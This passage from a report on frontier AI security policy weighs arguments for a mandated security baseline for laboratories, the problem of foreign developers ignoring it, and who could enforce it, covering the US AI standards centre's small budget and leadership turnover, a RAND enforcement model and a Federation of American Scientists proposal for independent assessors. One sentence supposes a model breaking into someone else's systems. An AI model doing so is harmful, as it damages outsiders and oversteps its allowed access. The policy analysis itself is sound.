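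Opponents reply that laboratories already have good reason to protect models that cost so much to train, and that many have the money and expertise to do it. This argument is fair for theft by competitors but weaker for harm to outsiders, because a laboratory doesn't suffer all the damage when its model breaks into someone else's systems. A mandate also works only on the companies it covers. If a third laboratory in another country ignored the rule and released on time, the two in the example could be in the same position as before the mandate. Mitch and colleagues mention Chinese developers as the obvious case.

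### Who would do the checking

A government that wants to enforce a baseline needs people who can tell whether a laboratory meets it. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

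A director hired in April to run the centre lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as well. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

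Under RAND's first model, such a body would have to review security plans, inspect laboratories and investigate incidents while competing with those laboratories for staff. With its present budget, the centre could probably do this thoroughly for only a few companies, and it would have fewer resources for each if it also had to cover hubs, registries and contractors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June executive order the director of the NSA sets the standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would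 assess. The proposal concerns tests of models' capabilities, but the same centres could also inspect how laboratories protect their models.
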